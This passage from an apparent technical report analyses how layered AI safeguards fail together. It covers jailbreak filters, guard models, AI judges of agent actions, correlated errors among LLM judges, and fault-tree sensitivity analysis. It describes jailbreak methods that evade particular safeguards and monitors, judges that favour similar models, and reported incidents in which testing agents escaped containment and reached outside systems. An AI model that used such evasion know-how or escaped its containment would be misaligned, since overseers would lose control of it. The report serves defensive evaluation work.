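To measure how often safeguards miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the 800 final prompts from one complete set of genetic attacks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them. The phi between these two safeguards was exactly 1, but each also had a phi of 1 with the undefended model. Without that comparison, a developer could have concluded that both safeguards block some attacks and miss the same ones, when neither had blocked anything.

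A safeguard can also block many prompts and still add almost no protection. When the researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with stronger safety training, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway, so the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard (phi 0.965).

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the same problem for safety monitors, partly because the model and the monitor both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. A harmful request in milder language is therefore more likely to get past both. The tests covered only single messages in English, and much of the detailed analysis used one target model.

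This could greatly change the monitor's miss probability in the worked example. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests in a test, but the model would refuse 80% of those requests by itself. If the monitor catches 98% of the requests the model refuses, it catches only 58% of the ones the model answers. The relevant miss probability is then 42%, which raises the residual failure rate from 3.8 to 9.6 a year. Developers should measure a monitor's misses only on events that would otherwise cause harm.

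### The assembled stack

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six weaker safeguards as one stack, 57% of requests got through. The predicted rate was 47%, the share of requests that had beaten all six separately. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards. Each pair let through 7 to 9 percentage points more requests than predicted, and none did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

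The study attributes these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attacks could also produce them. If two runs against an undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation (phi) of 0.62 between the runs, about 67% of requests succeed in both. The same method would therefore predict a success rate of 67% instead of 74%, which is 7 points too low, even with no safeguards to interact. The method counts only requests that succeed in every run, whereas a real attacker needs to succeed only once. The study gives good reason not to predict a stack's performance this way, but these gaps are weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with one another.

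Multiplying the six success rates gives a much worse prediction, 14%, because each rate already includes the requests that fail against the bare model, so the model's own resistance is counted six times. Counting that resistance once and then multiplying only the reduction due to each safeguard gives a prediction of about 62%. The measured rate is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 62%. In a fault tree, the model's own refusal should therefore be a separate event under the AND gate, and each safeguard's miss probability should cover only requests the model would have answered.

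The evidence of interaction is stronger on harmless prompts, where no attacker's luck is involved. Out of 100 such prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

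Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model improved security very little. The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) and the guard model alone let through 9 (3.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. Without the guard model, the success rate rises about 25-fold. On these figures, the guard model ranks first by a wide margin, and a developer could drop the other six and cut refusals of harmless prompts from 83% to 26%.

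That would be a bad decision if attackers used the rewriting method. Against this attack, the guard model let through 19% of requests, hardly fewer than the 22% that succeeded with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the genetic attack, let through only 7%, so a safeguard's rank can change from last to first depending on the attack. The guard could detect the genetic search's framing sentences as an attack, but the rewriting model made the request itself look harmless, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

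### What carries over to newer systems

Both target models have seven billion parameters and date from 2023, and the test covered 100 requests, each in a single message. The grading was also imperfect. One of the researchers labelled 80 answers on which the AI grader had been consistent, and agreed with it on 63. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the baseline correlation only from 0.620 to 0.594, and there was still no pair without the guard whose correlation exceeded the baseline.

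The Llama-2 results suggest that the exact numbers won't transfer to other models. The genetic attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests with no safeguards, and the correlation between repeated attacks varied from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable for comparison. Difficulty explained 34% of the association among the pairs without the guard model, less than half its share on Vicuna. None of 300 attacks got past the full stack, but it also refused every harmless prompt.

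Better safeguards make this kind of measurement harder. In Anthropic's tests of its latest filters, only one attack met the standard for success, which is too few to calculate a correlation. Developers of current systems would have to weaken their safeguards for the test or count less serious failures, and either change would measure something slightly different. The method is still useful, because most tests of newer systems would be better if they included a run without safeguards and attacks on all the safeguards together.

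### Fixed rules and AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Yang tested four AI judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules on 1,119 proposed actions, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them. The rules look for patterns in the text of the action, while the judges are language models that read the action and give a verdict.

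| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. By this measure, the two judges together are equivalent to 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with a judge to 2.1.

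This difference affects which safeguard to add next. When Yang added the rules to a group of three judges, the rules caught between 17 and 28 dangerous actions that all three judges had missed, depending on the group. Adding a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the combined system was no better because every group of three judges already caught the additional actions.

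These figures count an action as missed if a safeguard only referred it to a human. That choice can change a ranking. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and its miss rate is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The right figure depends on whether a person is available to look at the referral before the agent acts.

Yang's results don't establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The data failed his planned formal test of independence because there were too few joint misses to rule out considerable dependence. The rules' developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the 87 dangerous actions, and the sample was too small to show that a judge's misses overlap less with the rules' than with another judge's. Yang also used a separate collection from another team, on which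 every safeguard missed most cases. There, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was only about halfway between complete overlap and the level expected under independence. Nobody in these tests was trying to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

Still, it is reasonable to expect that fixed rules and language models will miss different things, and this is the best available evidence that they do. The study by Alotaibi and Ahmed doesn't contradict that evidence. Their token-anomaly filter also used no model, but it blocked too little for its independence from the other safeguards to help.

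### Errors shared across language models

Yang found little benefit from mixing judges from different companies. Other researchers have found the same on ordinary questions with known answers, where errors are common enough to study in detail.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average phi correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of reviewers. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would reach about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member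 reached 71.8% alone. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

These figures describe voting, but safeguards usually work by veto, where any one of them can stop the harm. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, or 5.1%. Since each judge was wrong about a third of the time, 2.6 independent judges would all be wrong equally often. The panel works slightly better by veto than by vote, but still falls far short of nine independent checks.

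The gap between a majority vote and a rule that lets any one reviewer veto can be much wider. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Letting any one reviewer block an output will catch more harmful outputs than a majority vote, but it will also block every output that any reviewer flags by mistake.

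Kohli's standard of correctness probably exaggerates the shared errors somewhat. A third of the questions were those on which human annotators disagreed most, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong even when it agreed with a large minority of them. To allow for this, Kohli grouped questions by how much the annotators disagreed, but that disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and the independent panel on the main task. This is compatible with the 71% in the test of seven safeguards, because that test measured difficulty by how often attacks on the same undefended model had succeeded.

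Using models from several companies may do little to reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style nor the random starting point of training simply explained their shared errors. Different models still had an average error correlation of 0.24, though this was lower than the 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same model with different random starts.

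The problem may grow as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared up to 349 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend. They use a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models:

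similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of their errors than of weaker models' errors.

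Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. They asked nine judges to mark other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the model it watches may therefore be most lenient where that model is wrong.

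The same pattern appears in programming, where errors are easier to define. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then combined the rest in groups that decided by majority vote. Groups of five raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. Groups from a single model achieved 24% of that gain. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, and the programs failed together more often on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Rare failures often involve unusual inputs, so an average correlation may understate how often they coincide.

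Partial independence can still reduce failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs' failures were clearly not independent, but majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, from 387 to 131.

If the red team and the outside reviewers in the worked example both relied on AI tools whose misses were correlated at Kohli's average phi of 0.39, failures would rise from 3.8 to 5.6 a year, nearly as many as with the earlier phi of 0.5. That average comes from a very different task, so the result only illustrates the size of the effect. Still, it suggests that a developer who automates both kinds of testing should check whether the second finds anything the first missed.

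### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

For future AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, nobody can run such tests yet. Dung and Mai instead reason about the conditions in which different alignment techniques might fail. Alignment techniques are ways of training or designing an AI so that it behaves as people intend. They consider seven:

- Learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
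- Learning from AI feedback uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity behind a behaviour.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.
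- Iterated amplification has a human divide hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

The columns of the table are conditions that might defeat a technique. Developers may be unwilling to accept the burden of using it. AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in general. Checking work may be little easier than doing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

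| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Faked good behaviour | Collusion | Narrow bad training | Checking is hard | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
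| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique. The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training have nearly identical rows, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

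By the same reasoning, Scientist AI and representation engineering look even better together, since the table lists no weakness they share. But the cost column differs from the others, because developers who refuse to pay for Scientist AI won't have it when representation engineering fails. It is also unclear whether methods designed for today's models would work on a system as different as Scientist AI.

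The table contains no measurements; Dung and Mai make clear that it is a theoretical judgement. Some entries also contradict the paper's text. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but both entries in the table are "no". The entry for whether Scientist AI is vulnerable to very capable systems is "unclear", although they write that it is. If the table matched the text, iterated amplification would have four weaknesses instead of two.

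Even a perfectly accurate table would not give the correlation between safeguards' misses. A "yes" means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure in that condition, and that chance could be 5% or 95%. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, and some conditions may occur together. For instance, a sudden jump in capability could make it easier for a model to fake good behaviour. The number of shared weaknesses depends, too, on how finely the analyst divides the conditions.

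The seven-safeguard study is a reason for caution, because Alotaibi and Ahmed also had a plausible theory. They expected safeguards around the same model to fail together because they all depend on it, but their data could be explained without that shared dependence. Dung and Mai's comparison is therefore best used to choose which combinations to test first.

### Incidents during security tests

In 2026, several AI agents reached outside systems while developers or evaluators were testing their hacking abilities. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites reports of these incidents by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Ordinary safeguards were weakened or switched off during the tests, and agents got around containment measures or used network connections that were open to them.

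Pan and colleagues divide the failures into four levels: the agent found a way out of the test environment, it kept going past the intended boundary, it affected real systems without permission, and people did not oversee the environment closely enough. These failures are unlikely to be independent, though a fault tree might list them as separate events. An agent that finds a way out can more easily cross the boundary and affect real systems, and weak oversight makes each step easier.

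A decision to test an agent without its usual restrictions is a clear common cause of failure, because it can remove several layers at once, even if they work in very different ways. Neither the study of seven safeguards nor the study of agent actions would detect this, because both measured what safeguards miss while they are running.

If the developer in the worked example buys a second monitor with the same coverage and miss probability, and the two fail independently, the failure rate falls from 3.8 to about 0.7 a year. But if 5% of the harmful events that get past testing occur in internal evaluations where both monitors are off, the rate is about 1.7 a year, and more than half of the failures come from those evaluations. Keeping one monitor on during evaluations would then help more than adding a third monitor, which would barely reduce the rate.

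It is harder to say whether the incidents shared a cause with *one another*. Similar circumstances are not enough to show this; several incidents would have to trace back to the same source, such as a faulty configuration or test environments built by one contractor. Those incidents would then be closer to one failure repeated than to several independent failures, and fixing the shared cause could prevent more incidents than improving any single safeguard.

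The incidents also don't provide enough data to calculate a beta factor or a failure rate. Pan and colleagues use such cases to classify causes but don't calculate rates from them, because the reports omit the number of comparable tests that took place without an incident. A developer could collect the missing figures by recording, for every evaluation, which safeguards were off, who configured the environment and whether the agent tried to leave it.

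## Expert estimates and sensitivity analysis

Nobody has measured most of the numbers needed to rank AI safeguards. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), reliable methods for estimating risks are lacking, which makes it hard to tell when an AI system has exceeded a risk threshold. A developer who still has to rank safeguards can ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, then check how much the ranking changes when those estimates vary.

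### A survey of perceived effectiveness

In 2024, researchers asked 303 specialists to rate 27 measures for reducing systemic risks from the largest general-purpose AI models, and 76 of them responded. The specialists worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons or discrimination. For each of four kinds of risk, they rated whether a measure would be effective on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". Each then chose the ten measures they thought would together reduce the risks most.

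The table gives some of the results. "Weapons risks" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with other serious threats to public health.

| Measure | Chosen among the best ten | Agree that it would reduce weapons risks |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 64% | 87% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 55% | 91% |
| Whistleblower protections | 54% | 75% |
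| Risk assessments before release | 53% | 86% |
| Input and output filters | 42% | 84% |
| Bug bounties | 32% | 64% |
| Training the model to be harmless | 17% | 46% |

Third-party audits were the most popular choice and unlearning the least. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited, so the results are weak evidence of what the people who run these safeguards think of them.

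These percentages can't replace miss probabilities because they measure how many experts expect an effect, not how large an effect they expect. Suppose every expert thinks measure A prevents 5% of serious failures, while half think measure B prevents 80% and the other half think it prevents none. Then 100% of the experts consider A effective and only 50% consider B effective, but the average estimated reduction is 5% for A and 40% for B.

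Participants also had to assume that the law required every measure, companies implemented it properly and a capable regulator oversaw compliance. This probably makes audits look more effective than they are, because it excludes conflicts of interest like those in the Gujarat trial.

The 27 measures don't match the safeguards in the worked example either. Red-teaming wasn't listed separately. Some experts treated it as part of a third-party audit, and there was a suggestion to add coordinated red-teaming to the list. The experts' choices of ten measures give a little information about overlap, since a sensible expert would leave out a measure that the other nine make redundant. For instance, giving outside researchers deeper access to models ranked higher on its own than in combinations. The researchers who ran the survey warn that such differences might only reflect inconsistent answers,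 since the survey was long.

The result for audits can reverse when survey participants are asked a different question. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked participants how desirable and feasible various policies were, and mandatory audits ranked among the least promising categories. Someone could consistently believe that a well-run audit finds many flaws and that a law requiring audits would be a mistake.

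Other surveys do collect probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. But these probabilities cover whole categories of risk, so a developer can't use them to work out how much a filter or a red team reduces the risk.

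### Breaking a risk into questions that experts can answer

Experts may give better estimates when the questions are narrower. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method based on this idea. Analysts choose a set of harmful scenarios, break each into parameters, and estimate those parameters for a world without AI. They then choose tests whose scores indicate what an AI can do, ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each parameter, and combine the answers.

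A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had an AI that could solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts set their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. In a version of the Delphi method, the experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer alone again.

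To test whether their reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for each. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and three altered numbers, and the other nine probabilities could still contain errors that neither he nor the analysts noticed.

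In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind,

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies conditional probabilities, as in an AND gate:

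chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows leading into it. The AI's test scores are at the root. Higher scores raise the probability of success at several steps, so the model includes one cause of success that those steps share.

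Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, with ten parameters and five levels of AI capability. This could require 50 estimates from each expert per round, each with bounds and a written reason. The process takes weeks or months, and the other eight scenarios would have needed thousands more estimates. For those eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert personas.

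### Human and AI estimators

The human experts varied widely in how well their stated uncertainty matched their disagreement with the group. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline value without AI, and seems to have overlooked that baseline.

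On the ransomware scenario, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI estimators'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The AI personas also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all the personas used the same model.

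In two of the nine scenarios, the AI estimators' answers implied that current AI *reduces* the total risk, partly because they predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the estimators also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed the very high values that had pulled up the average. A change in how an estimator expresses uncertainty can therefore look like a change in risk. Anyone who uses AI estimators for a ranking should check that they reproduce the baseline's ranges when nothing has changed.

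Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty in total damage. They compared the distribution of total damage with the distribution that would remain if one factor were known exactly. Their measure, Borgonovo's delta, is half the area between the two curves, averaged over that factor's possible values. It is 0 if knowing the factor would not change the distribution. All four factors contributed to a similar extent, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty.

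The model's most important limitation for ranking safeguards is that it doesn't include any. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open model. A developer could use the method to estimate how often harm would occur without safeguards (the "triggers" in the worked example), but would still need miss probabilities from another source. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

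### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis is to vary one input over its plausible range, hold the others at their best guesses and record how the result changes. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the worked example. Phi is the correlation between red-teaming's misses and review's misses.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Failures a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
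| Monitor's miss probability | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 2.4 to 11 | 8.6 |
| Red-teaming's miss probability | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Review's miss probability | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Share of events the monitor never sees | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 2.4 to 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 3.8 to 7.5 | 3.7 |

For a miss probability, the last column equals the Birnbaum importance (how steeply the failure rate rises with that probability) multiplied by the width of the range. The monitor's miss probability gives 18 × 0.48 = 8.6. The share of events the monitor never sees has the same slope, 18, but its range is only 0.28 wide, so it gives 5.0. The monitor's miss probability therefore ranks first mainly because the developer knows so little about it. If a good test narrowed that range to between 0.05 and 0.15, its value in the last column would fall to 1.8 and it would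 rank last, even though the monitor had not changed.

This kind of analysis is easy to explain and often catches mistakes in the tree, but it can't show what happens when several guesses are wrong together. If misses are independent, the tree gives 0.16 failures a year with the other four inputs at their most favourable values and 47 with all four at their worst. None of the ranges in the table comes close to either figure.

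The effect of one input also depends on the others. Raising the monitor's miss probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 7.2 failures a year if the red team misses 40% of flaws, but 14.4 if it misses 80%.

### Drawing all the inputs at once

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. A computer draws a random value for each input from a distribution that represents the analyst's beliefs about it, calculates the failure rate, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of failure rates.

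Each input needs a distribution. Murray and colleagues used one called PERT for quantities such as the number of attackers. It is a smooth hump with a minimum, a maximum and a peak at the best guess, and its average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Applying it to the ranges above, with phi at 0, gives averages of 43% for the red team's misses, 52% for the reviewers', 15% for the monitor's, and 12% for the share of events the monitor never sees. All four averages are higher than the best guesses because each range extends further above its best guess than below it. The average failure rate is 5.7 a year, 50% higher than the 3.8 that the best guesses give. Roughly seven out of ten simulations give more than 3.8, and most fall between about 2 and 11. A developer who reports only the best-guess result would understate the expected number of failures.

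Analysts must also choose how to combine estimates from several experts. In each simulation, Murray and colleagues drew every value from the same expert, which preserves links between that expert's estimates. For example, an expert who expects many attackers may also expect each one to succeed often. Drawing the number of attackers from one expert and the chance of success from another would break that link and produce too few very high and very low totals.

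### How much of the uncertainty comes from each input

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the simulated results among the inputs. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

S = Var(average of Y, given X) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned X exactly and nothing else. The total index also counts X's interactions with the other inputs:

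T = average of Var(Y, given every input except X) / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X is the share of the variance in the result that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input *except* X. An input with a total index near 0 can stay at its best guess without affecting the result much. A common method for estimating both first-order and total indices takes N × (number of inputs + 2) simulations, where N is the base sample size. With four inputs and an N of 10,000, that is 60,000 simulations, which a computer can run in seconds for a fault tree this small.

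| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's miss probability | 31% | 35% |
| Red-teaming's miss probability | 25% | 30% |
| Review's miss probability | 25% | 30% |
| Share of events the monitor never sees | 11% | 13% |

The first-order indices add up to 93%. The remaining 7% comes from interactions, which exist because the tree multiplies its inputs. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every input involved.

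The order is the same as in the one-at-a-time table, but the unseen share looks much less important. Its difference of 5.0 was almost as large as the reviewers' 5.3, yet it accounts for less than half as much variance. Most of its range lies above the best guess, where the PERT distribution puts little probability.

Treating an uncertain input as fixed makes all the others look more important than they are. So far, the simulation has fixed the number of triggers at 100 a year, which is probably the least certain number in the example. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 500, with 100 still the best guess, the trigger frequency has a first-order index of 46%, and the index for the monitor's miss probability falls from 31% to 13%.

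Variance can also be a poor summary when a few simulations give enormous values. In the human experts' version of the ransomware model, the average increase in risk was higher than the increase in at least three quarters of the simulations. Sobol indices would mostly describe what drives the extreme cases. Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions, so it is better suited to such results.

### When the inputs are correlated

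Dividing the variance among the inputs works only if they are independent, and they often aren't. If the system's flaws are harder to find than expected, the red team and the reviewers will both have higher miss probabilities than the analyst guessed. This correlation between the analyst's errors in the two estimates is separate from phi, which describes whether the two groups miss the same flaws. The correlation can be high even if phi is 0.

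Correlated inputs make Sobol indices hard to interpret. The share of flaws that survives testing is the product of the two miss probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the two logarithms are normally distributed and equally uncertain, with a correlation of ρ. For each of them,

S = (1 + ρ) / 2 and T = (1 − ρ) / 2

With ρ at 0.8, the red team's and the reviewers' miss probabilities each have a first-order index of 90% and a total index of 10%. Learning the red team's miss probability would remove 90% of the variance, because the analyst would also learn a lot about the reviewers'. Once the analyst knows the reviewers' figure, learning the red team's removes only the remaining 10%. The first-order indices add up to 180%, and an analyst who looked only at the total indices might wrongly conclude that neither input mattered.

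The best remedy is usually to put the shared cause into the model. The analyst can add an input for how hard the flaws are to detect, let both miss probabilities depend on it, and draw the remaining differences independently. If the cause is unknown, the analyst can divide the variance between the two inputs using Shapley's method for sharing credit, which would give each 50%. The shares always add up to 100%, but they no longer show how much the analyst would gain by measuring either input.

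The two miss probabilities limit how high phi can be. Phi can reach 0.8 when the red team misses 40% of flaws and the reviewers miss 50%. If the red team misses 20% and the reviewers 90%, phi can't exceed 0.17, because the red team must have found most of the flaws the reviewers missed. A simulation that draws phi independently of the miss probabilities will produce impossible cases, such as more flaws surviving both tests than survive one of them. The indices above leave phi out for this reason. An analyst who wants to include it can draw a number between 0 and 1 to set the overlap, where 0 means independence and 1 means the maximum possible overlap.

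### Reporting ranks as probabilities

A simulation can also rank the safeguards in every run. The share of runs in which each safeguard comes first shows how much the ranking depends on guesses. The table gives these shares for two questions, using the same distributions as before. The lower row uses the invented prices from the earlier cost table and assumes they don't depend on the miss probabilities.

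| Question | Red-teaming | Review | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguard would add the most failures if lost? | 9% | 4% | 87% |
| Which improvement costs least per failure prevented? | 21% | 0% | 37% for better detection, 42% for wider coverage |

We can be fairly confident that losing the monitor would do more damage than losing any other safeguard. The two cheapest improvements are nearly tied. Under the best-guess estimates, halving the monitor's coverage gap costs $300,000 per failure prevented, and halving the red team's misses costs $316,000. Ranking coverage first and red-teaming second would match these estimates but suggest a larger difference than they show.

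Review never comes first in the lower row. If misses are independent, halving the reviewers' misses prevents the same number of failures as halving the red team's, but it costs $400,000 more. So a rank can stay the same even when the miss probability used to calculate it is very uncertain.

These shares describe the analyst's beliefs. If the monitor's true miss probability lies outside the range of 2% to 50%, or if the safeguards share a cause of failure, the 87% is wrong. More simulations won't correct it, because they reduce only the random error, which would already be about half a percentage point with 10,000 runs.

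The probability that an option ranks first also doesn't measure how much worse a wrong choice would be. Suppose the developer pays for wider coverage and the monitor's miss probability turns out to be 11% instead of 10%. Red-teaming would have been cheaper, but only by about $2,000 per failure prevented. If the miss probability is 30%, wider coverage costs $386,000 per failure prevented, compared with $130,000 for better detection. A useful report would give both the chance that another option is better and how much better it would be.

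### What to measure and what to improve

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain estimates most affect the result, but it is often read as a list of safeguards to improve. In the worked example, the monitor's miss probability tops both sensitivity tables because it might be far higher than 10%. At the best guesses, perfect detection would prevent only 1.8 failures a year, while a perfect red team would prevent 3.8. Testing would show whether the monitor is worse than estimated. If the test confirms the 10%, the developer has no new reason to improve the monitor.

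Trigger frequency accounts for the largest share of the variance in the number of failures once the simulation includes it, so it is the best thing to measure for a developer who wants to know how many failures to expect. It does not affect which safeguard ranks first, because doubling the triggers doubles the failures that every safeguard prevents. It could still affect whether an improvement is worth its price.

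So the input most worth measuring depends on the decision the developer faces. In the choice between improvements, the red team's and the reviewers' miss probabilities cancel out of the comparison as well, although together they account for half of the variance in the failure rate. Only the monitor's two numbers can change the order. With the coverage gap at 10%, the cheapest improvement is

- wider coverage, if the monitor misses less than about 11% of the events it sees
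- better red-teaming, if it misses between about 11% and 16%
- better detection, if it misses more than about 16%.

A test with about 400 harmful events would measure a miss probability of 10% to within three percentage points. That might not settle the choice between coverage and red-teaming, but a mistake in that case would do little harm. The test would very likely reveal a monitor that misses 30%, in which case choosing wrongly would triple the harm. The same effort spent on measuring the red team would improve the estimate of total failures but would not affect this decision.

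Murray and colleagues expect risk models to show where new evaluations would reduce the most uncertainty and which steps in an attack are bottlenecks that a safeguard could block. Their cyber model illustrates why these two questions need separate calculations. The factors that accounted for the increase in risk from AI varied by type of attack, but all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The number of attempts per attacker is therefore as useful to measure as the other three, even though it was never the largest driver of the increase.

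### Changing the structure of the tree

All of these methods change the numbers in the tree but not its structure, which an analyst can be equally unsure about. In the earlier example, the failure rate rose from 3.8 to 13.3 a year if the developer repaired a flaw only when both the red team and the reviewers reported it. That is higher than any figure in the one-at-a-time table, even though every miss probability stays at its best guess.

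The repair rule also changes which improvement is best. The table shows the effect of each improvement under the two rules.

| Improvement | Failures prevented if one report is enough | Cost per failure prevented | Failures prevented if both must report | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
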